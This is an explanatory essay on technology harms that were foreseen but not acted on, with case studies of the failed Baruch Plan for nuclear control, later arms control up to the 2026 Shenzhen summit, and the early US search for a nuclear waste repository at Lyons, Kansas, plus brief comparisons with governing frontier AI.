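# Technology problems that were foreseen but not acted on: nuclear arms, nuclear waste, data privacy, orbital debris and AI

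## What it means for a problem to be foreseen but not acted on

People have often predicted a technology's harms years or decades before anyone dealt with them. This is just as common outside technology. After a war, an epidemic or a financial collapse, investigators tend to find an earlier report or memo that described the danger. Scholars of armed conflict call this the warning-response gap. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, wrote that specialists in prevention disagree about much but agree that early warning is essential. Much of the later work asks why a warning is so often not enough.

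The best-known name for this pattern is the "predictable surprise". *Predictable surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2004) applied the term to disasters that leaders should have seen coming. *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) repeats the 2004 definition of a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it.

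One of Bazerman's examples is the attack of September 11, 2001. American officials knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that hijackers in 1994 had tried to fly an Air France airliner into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 they learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven airliners at once and to crash a light plane full of explosives into the headquarters of the CIA. Between them, government auditors and a commission under Vice President Al Gore had also described lax screening at airports. Nobody knew that four airliners would be the weapons, and Bazerman grants that perhaps nobody could have known. He applies the word "predictable" to the broader danger that airline security had serious holes, which attackers could exploit in many ways.

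It is debatable whether that is enough to call the attack foreseen. Bazerman argues that sealing every cockpit door, at a cost of about $1 billion, would have prevented the attack. But cockpit doors stood out from a long list of possible precautions only after the attack. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes any such judgement suspect. The definition also requires "all the information", a standard that few real cases clearly meet.

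### Warnings, signs and lead time

A warning is a public or official statement, made before the harm, that a named technology will cause a named problem. Private worries, general complaints that technology is moving too fast, and events that look ominous only in retrospect do not count. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016), who study warnings of war and mass atrocity, ask for a similar separation of signs and indications from actual warnings. The hijacking of 1994 was a sign, while an official report that airport screening is lax comes much closer to a warning because it describes a weakness that someone can fix.

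The distinction affects how many problems count as foreseen but not acted on. Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, tested the common claim that good warnings are plentiful and that those in power disregard them, for which the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a standard example. In the university's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), a short account of his team's findings, he challenges writers who blame decision-makers for lacking receptivity and political will. Citing research into cases from Rwanda to Crimea in 2014, PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) reports that the literature widely overestimates the supply of warnings. It also draws close parallels with the early response to the coronavirus.

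The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* takes the opposite view of some of the same events. Its examples include the president's intelligence briefing of August 6, 2001, Crimea, COVID-19, the fall of the Afghan government in 2021 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. In each case, it argues, the analysis was sound but the warning did not lead to a decision. Outsiders can rarely check such claims because many of the reports stay secret. The two positions may also concern different material, because an intelligence service can hold a precise warning that never appears in the public record. Neither position establishes how good the warnings about a given technology were. Judging that requires reading each warning and checking its date, the harm it names and the people it reached.

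Lead time is the number of years between the first specific warning and the point at which the harm arrives or becomes hard to reverse. For a harm that builds up slowly, the point at which it becomes hard to reverse matters more. A gas that stays in the atmosphere or a fragment that stays in orbit can make damage unavoidable long before anyone feels it, so the time to prevent it runs out while conditions still look normal. The gap between foresight and action is the period after a specific warning in which no adequate remedy is in place, and it can last longer than the lead time.

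A long lead time leaves room for trial and error, and it allows early measures, which tend to be cheaper, as NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* argues about preventing conflict. Short lead times take both advantages away, which is one reason the subject interests people who study AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, which would leave institutions far less time than they are built for.

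### From warning to remedy

Before a danger can be remedied, someone has to notice the problem and state it specifically. Those able to act then have to believe the statement and decide to act. They or others have to carry out the decision and, if the danger persists, keep the remedy up. A response can stop at any of these steps, and Bazerman's account of climate change up to the mid-2000s shows responses stopping at several of them.

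Newspapers took up global warming in the 1930s to explain a long warm spell, and lost interest once cooler weather returned. By the end of the century most experts accepted the problem as fact. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called for greenhouse emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2010, but the United States refused to ratify it. Bazerman thinks that President Clinton and Vice President Gore may well have recognised the problem and given it priority, but they could not act without Congress, which did neither. A warning may persuade one part of a government without persuading another.

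Other breaks are easier to see in research on conflict. Wulf and Debiel (2010), in *Systemic Disconnects*, examined why regional organisations fail to use their early-warning systems. They found that decision-makers need information tailored to their choices, but advisers give them general reports that violence may break out. This is a failure at the second step, because the warning exists but is too general to act on. Foreign ministry officials also have to decide whom to believe, since warnings come from their own diplomats and analysts as well as from journalists and aid workers. Meyer lists the relationship between source and recipient among the few factors that shape whether a warning persuades. At a later step, even robust warning systems rarely prompt timely political action, and few of them connect to measures designed for prevention, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

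The last step, maintaining the remedy, gets the least attention. An inspectorate can lose its budget because it has gone ten years without an incident.

Researchers divide the path differently. Bazerman and Watkins list three tasks: recognising the threat, giving it priority and mobilising resources against it. *Re-casting the Warning-Response-Problem* (2010), an article on armed conflict within states, lists four steps: noticing, accepting, prioritising and responding. The finer division above separates the specific statement of a problem from the noticing, and the first act from its upkeep, because long-lived technologies tend to run into trouble at those two points.

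Knowing the step at which a response stopped does not explain why it stopped. Bazerman attributes the failure to act before the September 2001 attacks mainly to a failure to prioritize the threat under Clinton and a failure to recognize it under George W. Bush, so the response to the same threat stalled at different steps under successive governments. On climate change, he goes further and treats the Bush administration's doubts about the science as political cover for refusing to make the problem a priority. He may be right, but he is inferring motive from public conduct, and an administration that sincerely doubted the science would have behaved in much the same way.

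### Three limits on a response

Behind the stalled steps lie three possible limits.

- **Foresight failure**: nobody acted because nobody predicted the problem, or because those who did got it wrong or put it too vaguely to guide a decision.
- **Incentive failure**: the prediction was good enough, but those able to act stood to lose by acting or to gain by waiting.
- **Missing means**: people saw the problem and some were willing to act, but no workable solution or enforceable agreement existed.

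Incentive failure is close to what people usually mean by a lack of political will. Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept the sacrifices that acting requires, and the evidence for it is money spent, laws passed or advantages given up. Speeches are poor evidence, because a leader can deplore a danger for years without giving anything up.

One deficiency Wulf and Debiel list is that governments "do not want or are unable to react". This combines two conditions with different remedies. An unwilling government needs a reason to change its mind, while one that is unable to react needs capacity or a partner.

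The reasons for inaction can also combine. Bazerman warns against explaining a social problem by a single cause, and gives the example of people who argue endlessly over whether promiscuity or lack of birth control causes teenage pregnancy, when both do. Interests can shape beliefs. He describes how the tobacco industry spread confusion about the effects of smoking, so what looked like public ignorance was partly the work of those who profited from it. A solution can be missing because nobody had an incentive to fund the search for it. Classifying a case under one reason therefore means judging which one, if removed, would have allowed a response.

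### The cost-loss rule

A simple piece of arithmetic, familiar from decisions about the weather, makes that judgement more exact. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent and *p* the probability of the loss without it. The cost-loss rule is to take the precaution when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose the precaution costs 2 billion dollars and the loss is 100 billion dollars. The threshold probability is 2 divided by 100, or 2%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 10 billion dollars, five times the cost of the precaution, so society should act.

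A decision-maker may weigh the costs and risks differently from society as a whole. Suppose one bears the whole 2 billion cost of acting but counts only 5% of the loss, or 5 billion, because the rest falls on other countries, other firms or people not yet born. The threshold probability for acting then becomes 2 divided by 5, or 40%, and this person does not act. Another decision-maker counts the whole loss but does not act either, because they believe its probability is 1%.

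| Decision-maker | Loss counted (billion dollars) | Probability believed | Expected loss (billion dollars) | Acts at a cost of 2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| Counts 5% of the loss | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | No |
| Counts 5% of the loss | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | No |
| Counts 5% of the loss | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Counts the whole loss | 100 | 1% | 1 | No |
| Counts the whole loss, after a better forecast | 100 | 10% | 10 | Yes |

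A better forecast is enough to persuade the decision-maker who puts the probability at 1%. The one who counts only 5% of the loss would still not act if the forecast rose from 10% to 30%, because it would have to exceed 40%. If that share fell to 1%, the counted loss would be 1 billion, and even certainty would not justify the expense.

The 5% could be the stake of one of twenty equal countries. Each would wait for a probability above 40% before paying alone. If all twenty split the cost, each would pay 0.1 billion against a loss of 5 billion, and the threshold would return to 2%. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if all acted, but each gains by leaving the cost to others. An agreement that binds all twenty would lead them to act at probabilities between 2% and 40%, where no country would act alone.

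The same calculation covers cases where people lacked an effective way to prevent the problem. The rule as stated assumes that the precaution removes the entire loss. If the best available precaution would avert only 1% of the damage, it would save at most 1 billion, so spending 2 billion on it would be a waste even if the disaster were certain. Research into a better precaution might still be worthwhile.

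The rule has limits. Weather forecasters can give trustworthy probabilities of rain because they learn within a day whether they were right. Nobody has a comparable record for a technology that does not yet exist, and two competent people may differ tenfold about *p*. Some losses cannot be given a monetary value. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which quantity people disagree about, and how far it would have to change to alter anyone's decision.

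### The counterfactual test

The question for each historical case is therefore whether a more accurate forecast, available at the time, would have changed the decision. To answer it, we replace the decision-maker's belief about the danger with the best forecast anyone could then have made, and keep everything else the same, including the costs, the decision-maker's share of the loss and the available remedies. If the decision changes, a lack of foresight prevented action. If it does not, we also suppose that the decision-maker had to take the entire loss into account. If the decision changes at this step, the obstacle was probably incentives. Otherwise, it was probably a lack of means.

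The phrase "available at the time" is meant to exclude hindsight. A fair assessment cannot assume that officials in 2000 knew the flight numbers of the September 2001 attacks, but it can assume that they could have interpreted the plots of 1994 and 1995 more carefully.

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a better forecast would have changed a decision, so the evidence is indirect. Private papers sometimes show what officials believed when they decided, and it also helps to look at how people responded as the forecast improved. Bazerman describes opponents of climate policy who moved over the decades from denying the problem, to denying responsibility for it, to calling it too expensive to fix. When people keep changing their reasons but not their position, a better forecast probably would not have changed their minds. However, forecasts also reach voters, and a warning that does not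 persuade a minister may still change what voters will tolerate. The test therefore has to consider the pressure on a decision as well as what any one person believed.

The cases are the nuclear arms race, nuclear waste, data privacy, orbital debris and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Leaded petrol and the ozone layer are included for comparison because both cases ended in action. Leaded petrol drew a warning in 1925 but went out of use worldwide only in 2021. Nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer for some forty years, but governments heeded the warning when it came. A study of failures alone would find greed, delay and doubt in every case, but it could not show whether the successes had to overcome just as much of each.

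## The Baruch Plan and the failure to prevent a nuclear arms race, 1944 to 1949

Scientists predicted a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon. In a memorandum of July 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Franklin D. Roosevelt of one and argued that only international control of atomic energy could avert it. This meant binding rules, overseen by an international body, for atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, also gave warnings in the Jeffries Report of November 1944 and the Franck Report of June 1945. They expected the Soviet Union to end the American monopoly within a few years, because nobody could keep the science secret.

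Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, made the most precise early estimate. In September 1944 they advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave various figures, but from November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, eleven months later than Bush and Conant had estimated and about sixteen years earlier than Groves had.

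Groves believed that Soviet industry was too backward to repeat the American achievement, and that the United States and its allies could corner the world's high-grade uranium. He treated the uranium effort as a state secret, so few people could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, traces President Harry Truman's faith in a long American nuclear monopoly directly to Groves. It also cites a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet national income in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the country could afford a bomb despite its devastation.

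### From Bohr's memorandum to the vote of December 1946

Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August, and left the second meeting believing he had made an impression. Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr had not worked out how inspection would work, in what order countries would act, or what would happen to existing weapons.

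Bush and Conant went a little further in their September 1944 memo. They proposed that countries share scientific information freely, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and allow an international organisation to carry out inspections. They feared that too much secrecy could start an arms race. Little serious planning followed until the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the bomb public.

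In November 1945 Bush gave the new Secretary of State, James Byrnes, a plan in stages. A United Nations agency would first spread basic scientific knowledge. Inspections would follow, with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a modified version to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC).

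The most detailed scheme was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Tennessee Valley Authority chairman David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. He and his fellow consultants thought inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research under licence. This made violations easier to recognise, since any national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no one country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, plants and knowledge in phases.

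Two technical assumptions behind the scheme were wrong. Oppenheimer hoped that mixing another isotope into reactor fuel, called denaturing, would make the fuel useless for weapons. Groves and several scientists criticised the idea soon after publication. The consultants also assumed that uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine. By the 1950s it had proved far more abundant, as Summerscales (2026) recounts for the Los Alamos laboratory in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

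Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added penalties. Oppenheimer's group had left out enforcement because naming punishments would suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto in the Security Council. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only after controls were in place.

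Baruch presented the plan to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would still apply, would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws.

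On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not ensure the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The delegates kept meeting, but they admitted a stalemate in their third report, in May 1948, and suspended the talks in November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study), by which time the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb.

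### Why the order of steps was decisive

On paper, both the Baruch and Gromyko plans would have left no country with atomic weapons, but they differed over who would be vulnerable during the transition.

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two countries have agreed to disarm, and each can keep the agreement or cheat by secretly building bombs. Inspection is too weak to catch cheating in time. Each cell below gives the payoff to the United States first and the Soviet Union second. Sole possession of the bomb is worth 4, mutual disarmament 3, an arms race 1, and facing an armed rival without a bomb 0. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic dilemma.

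| | Soviet Union keeps the agreement | Soviet Union cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union keeps the agreement, the United States scores 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If the Soviet Union cheats, the United States scores 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 by cheating. The same scores apply to the Soviet Union, so each country scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would score by keeping the agreement.

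Better inspection changes this. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to rearm, which returns both to the arms race and a payoff of 1. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*,

which falls below 3 once *q* exceeds one third. Honesty now pays for a country that expects honesty in return. A country that expects to be cheated still does better by cheating, because keeping the agreement brings it only *q*, against 1 in an arms race. Good inspection makes an agreement possible, but the two sides still need some trust to reach it.

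Inspection also puts the inspected country at risk, because inspectors learn where its plants are and a rival could use that knowledge to bomb them. If this risk reduces the value of a working agreement to 3 − *s*, the country prefers an arms race once *s* exceeds 2. Zaidi and Dafoe think this trade-off "bit hard" in 1946. They find it difficult to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming an existential threat to the Soviet Union. In the game's terms, any inspection good enough to raise *q* above one third would have pushed *s* above 2.

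The table also shows both countries acting at once, whereas in practice one had to move first and risk the payoff of 0. If that country believes the other will follow with probability *p*, moving first has an expected payoff of 3*p*, which is better than an arms race only if *p* is above one third.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources first, while the United States went on making bombs. The United States could have stopped after the survey, having learned what it wanted and given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play on. Gromyko's plan would have left the United States just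 as exposed, because it would have had to destroy its bombs within three months with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the veto, a much less important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

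### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Besides the problems of inspection and sequence, the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and trust had been falling since early 1945. Clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have been enough to prevent the failure.

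Much of the support for control was also tentative or cynical. Baruch and his advisers wanted only a deal that required no substantial concession from the United States, and they were content with no deal, since they expected that to leave the country ahead for decades. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch as saying, "We've got it and they haven't." By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were both negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviets also hoped to pick up information about the bomb. Byrnes had set up the Acheson committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Stimson made his strongest plea for control in September 1945, just before he retired, when it carried little risk for him.

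American policy was muddled as well. Byrnes upset Truman by leaving key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow, and later had to restore them. Nobody in the government, including the president, had a clear idea of how many bombs existed. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

Secrecy caused that ignorance, and it did harm in other ways too. Groves could defeat critics by pointing out that they had not seen the information he had. In February 1946, reports of Soviet spies alarmed the public, which strengthened the military's position and weakened support for cooperation, even among scientists.

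Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they concentrate on the United States because historians have done far less work on the Soviet side. Their evidence that American support was shallow is therefore much fuller than their evidence about debates around Stalin.

### Would a better offer have succeeded?

Oppenheimer thought the United States had handled the negotiations badly. Writing in 1948, he accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why they failed, but not the only reason. He faulted Washington for working through United Nations bodies with little diplomatic power instead of going directly to the Soviet leadership, and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. He regarded the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position that could never have been a basis for agreement. Wu likewise criticises American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying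 too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. According to Summerscales, the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version at once.

Those who think an earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have worked can cite 1944, when it and the United States were allies and neither had a bomb. Truman passed up another chance at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, where he avoided telling Stalin plainly about the American bomb project.

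The evidence on Stalin's intentions suggests that a better offer would also have failed. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's personal files, most of them from the last three months of 1946. On 7 November his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested that the Soviet Union call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. This change seems to have been a response to criticism. Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and a month earlier a Soviet scientific adviser had complained that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Some forty years later Gromyko said he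 was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

A recollection made so long after the events is weak evidence by itself, though it is consistent with what Stalin did. Neither the cables nor Gromyko's memory can establish what an American disclosure in 1944 would have achieved. Soviet agents were already inside the Manhattan Project by then, so it would have surprised Stalin less than Bohr supposed, though it might still have built some trust. A more generous plan in 1946 would have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing, but nothing in the record suggests that Stalin would have accepted it.

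### Would a better forecast have changed the decision?

The counterfactual test here is to suppose that American leaders had the Bush-Conant estimate instead of Groves's, with everything else unchanged. Bush and Conant delivered this better forecast in September 1944, so it was available.

Officials who expected twenty years of monopoly would have rated having no agreement higher than the 1 in the bottom right-hand cell of the table. If they had rated it 3.5, they would have preferred it to perfect mutual disarmament, however good the inspection. A forecast of four years would have lowered that rating and might have produced a more serious offer. Bush and Conant, who believed the shorter estimate, did favour sharing science and accepting inspections.

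A more accurate forecast of the Soviet bomb might not have had a large effect. In surveys of September 1945, about 90% of Americans thought that other countries would soon build the bomb, yet about 70% still opposed sharing its secret. Many officials also believed that the United States could stay ahead in a race after its monopoly ended. Alarm could also have led to a preventive strike instead of a treaty. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of its progress might have led to war. However, the United States had only thirteen bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them.

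An agreement required Stalin's consent. He already knew about his own programme, and better American foresight would not have changed his mind. Wu similarly concludes that, over the period as a whole, officials only dimly understood how an arms race would work, but that it is unclear whether knowing more would have prevented one.

If both leaders had counted the whole loss, including the danger to other countries and later generations, they would have had reason to keep looking for a solution. Zaidi and Dafoe include leaders with far more foresight and concern about a race among the radically different circumstances that might have allowed control. But those leaders would still have had to find a solution. Denaturing did not work, uranium was too common to control, and nobody had a way to verify disarmament without exposing the country under inspection. The arms race was therefore mainly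 a failure of incentives, though the lack of a workable method of control would have remained a serious obstacle even with better incentives. Groves's error about the date was a failure of foresight, but a secondary one.

### How far the case applies to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that these years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. A historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore draw their lessons more from how people reasoned and bargained than from the failure of the talks.

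They also list the ways nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI, which matter for any proposal to control AI internationally.

| | Nuclear technology in its early years | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded it | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Governments guarded the technology closely, though the basic science was widely known | More public, international and widely held |
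| Spread | Few sites, uncertain economic value, high barriers to entry | A major economic technology in use worldwide, with lower barriers |
| Visibility of the danger | Easy to understand | Accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or seem fantastic |
| Safety | Accidents are easier to manage, because bombs and reactors are not adaptive systems | Accidents are probably harder to manage |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and controls on supply disrupt little industry | Harder on both counts |
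| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious plateau |

Most of these differences suggest that AI would be harder to control. Negotiators in 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen what two bombs did to two cities, whereas governments may have to decide about a new technology before they have seen comparable harm from it. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and were less locked into a zero-sum contest. What has happened to nuclear limits since 2021 makes that judgement look optimistic.

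### Arms control after 1949

Countries eventually agreed to much narrower controls than those proposed in 1946. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Its main job was to inspect and regulate, whereas the authority that Oppenheimer's group proposed would have owned the dangerous plants. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan all received peaceful help and went on to build weapons. Five countries had already tested a bomb by the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

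The arms race that Bohr had predicted went on regardless. The world had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947, more than a hundred in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The total was well over 50,000 by the mid-1980s and, by Williams's count, still about 27,000 in 2005.

Agreements to limit the American and Soviet arsenals began in 1972. By then satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let each country watch much of the other's programme from a distance, which made verification less intrusive. Each also had a large arsenal, so they could accept similar limits without either disarming first. These treaties limited the build-up and later reversed part of it, but did not abolish the weapons.

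New START, the last of them, was signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, and allowed each up to eighteen inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026.

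The end of New START left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, Lewis and Stein observed that week in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). They mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but Washington wanted a better treaty that included China. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the situation extremely dangerous and said future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

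China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the two larger powers to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits, which raises the same dispute as in 1946 over who must disarm first. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised to keep talking about reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits.

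## Nuclear waste in the United States: known since the 1950s, still without a repository

The plants that made the first American bombs also made radioactive waste, and the government has needed a permanent place for it ever since. Unlike ending the arms race, solving this problem did not require a rival power's consent. Experts described the problem early and proposed a solution, and Congress eventually passed a law to carry it out. The country still has no geological repository (a mined facility deep underground for permanent disposal) for the waste from its power stations.

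Two materials need a repository. Spent fuel is uranium fuel that has been in a reactor for several years and can no longer economically sustain a chain reaction. It comes out hot and highly radioactive, so operators keep it in pools of water for several years before moving it to dry casks. High-level waste is mainly the liquid that remains after a plant dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Some of the radioactive substances in both, such as caesium-137, lose half their radioactivity in about thirty years and nearly all of it within a few centuries. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half, and about a thousandth of it remains after 240,000 years. Other components last longer still. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) puts the isolation period for spent fuel at up to a million years, far longer than anyone can expect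 guards or governments to last.

### The advice of 1957

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. When it began work in 1947, it inherited large quantities of waste from wartime plants, especially at Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It stored the most dangerous liquid waste in underground tanks, some of which later leaked, while it looked for a permanent disposal method.

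At the AEC's request, the National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on Waste Disposal, which reported in 1957. According to Walker's *An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas*, the committee thought salt formations the most promising place for the waste because salt is dry and impermeable, and it deforms under pressure, which tends to close its cracks. Salt beds were also plentiful, cheap to mine and mostly in areas with few earthquakes. The committee called for research on the remaining technical questions. By the early 1960s most experts agreed that the AEC should solidify the liquid waste and bury it in a suitable formation.

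The 1957 report was closer to a proposal than a warning, since the AEC already recognized that it had a problem. The public became interested later. In the late 1950s a debate over fallout from weapons tests made people anxious about radiation, and protests then persuaded the AEC to stop granting new licences to dump low-level waste at sea. That waste was far less dangerous than the liquids in the tanks, which drew less attention.

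### The choice of Lyons, Kansas

Between 1959 and 1961, scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the first trials in an unused part of a salt mine at Hutchinson, Kansas. They injected non-radioactive liquids that simulated the heat of waste into cavities in the mine floor. The results were encouraging but inconclusive. For the next trials, Project Salt Vault, they chose an abandoned mine beneath Lyons, a farming town of about 4,500 people.

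The tests ran from November 1965 to January 1968. Researchers lowered canisters of highly radioactive fuel, brought from the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho, into steel-lined shafts in the mine floor, about a thousand feet underground. They wanted to learn how to move such material, what radiation does to salt, and whether heat would make the salt flow enough to weaken the mine. Early in 1970 they reported that they had resolved most of the major technical problems.

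The AEC was under pressure to show progress on waste. Officials in Idaho feared that waste at the testing station would reach the Snake River Plain Aquifer and contaminate the state's water. In June 1970 the AEC promised Senator Frank Church of Idaho that it would move the waste to a permanent site in another state, which it hoped to open within a decade. Utilities were also building reactors much faster than expected, and critics of nuclear power were citing waste as a reason to stop. The salt beds of central Kansas met the AEC's criteria for size, thickness and depth. Within them, the staff favoured the Lyons mine because the existing workings from Salt Vault would allow the earliest start.

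Many people in Lyons welcomed the idea, since a repository would bring jobs. The difficulty came from William Hambleton, a geologist who directed the Kansas Geological Survey and advised Governor Robert Docking. In April 1970 Hambleton told Docking that the AEC had done thorough work on the properties of salt, but that building a repository at a particular place required much more detailed information, which only careful drilling could supply. In June he and his staff listed what worried them about Lyons:

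- too little data on the quality and quantity of the groundwater
- old oil and gas holes in the area
- salt of uneven thickness, which might sag and fracture
- possible weaknesses in the surrounding rock

He thought that about six months of investigation would give useful answers.

The AEC's staff recommended Lyons on 12 June, while acknowledging that further geological studies could cast serious doubt on the site's suitability. The commissioners approved the choice three days later. On 17 June John Erlewine, who coordinated the waste programme, announced it at a press conference in Topeka. The same day, a National Academy panel that included Hambleton was meeting about thirty miles away in Lawrence to discuss the unanswered technical questions. Erlewine called the choice tentative and promised a final decision within six months. Hambleton had asked for about that much time, but the AEC had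 now publicly committed itself to a site before doing the studies.

### Objections about heat, radiation damage and retrieval

In November 1970 the Academy's waste committee called the Lyons site satisfactory, subject to more data and evaluation. The AEC emphasised the approval. Hambleton thought the committee's chairman had watered down the panel's conclusions. His geologists and army engineers drilled two deep holes and about forty shallow ones, and in December he set out his own conclusions in a preliminary report.

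His main concern was heat. He thought the AEC's equations for heat flow from the waste into the salt were too simple, and feared that excessive heat could fracture the rocks that sealed the salt, letting water in. He also thought the AEC had neglected radiation damage. Salt stores energy as it absorbs radiation, and he feared that a sudden release of that energy could cause small explosions inside the repository. The AEC also had no plan for removing the canisters if the site proved unsuitable.

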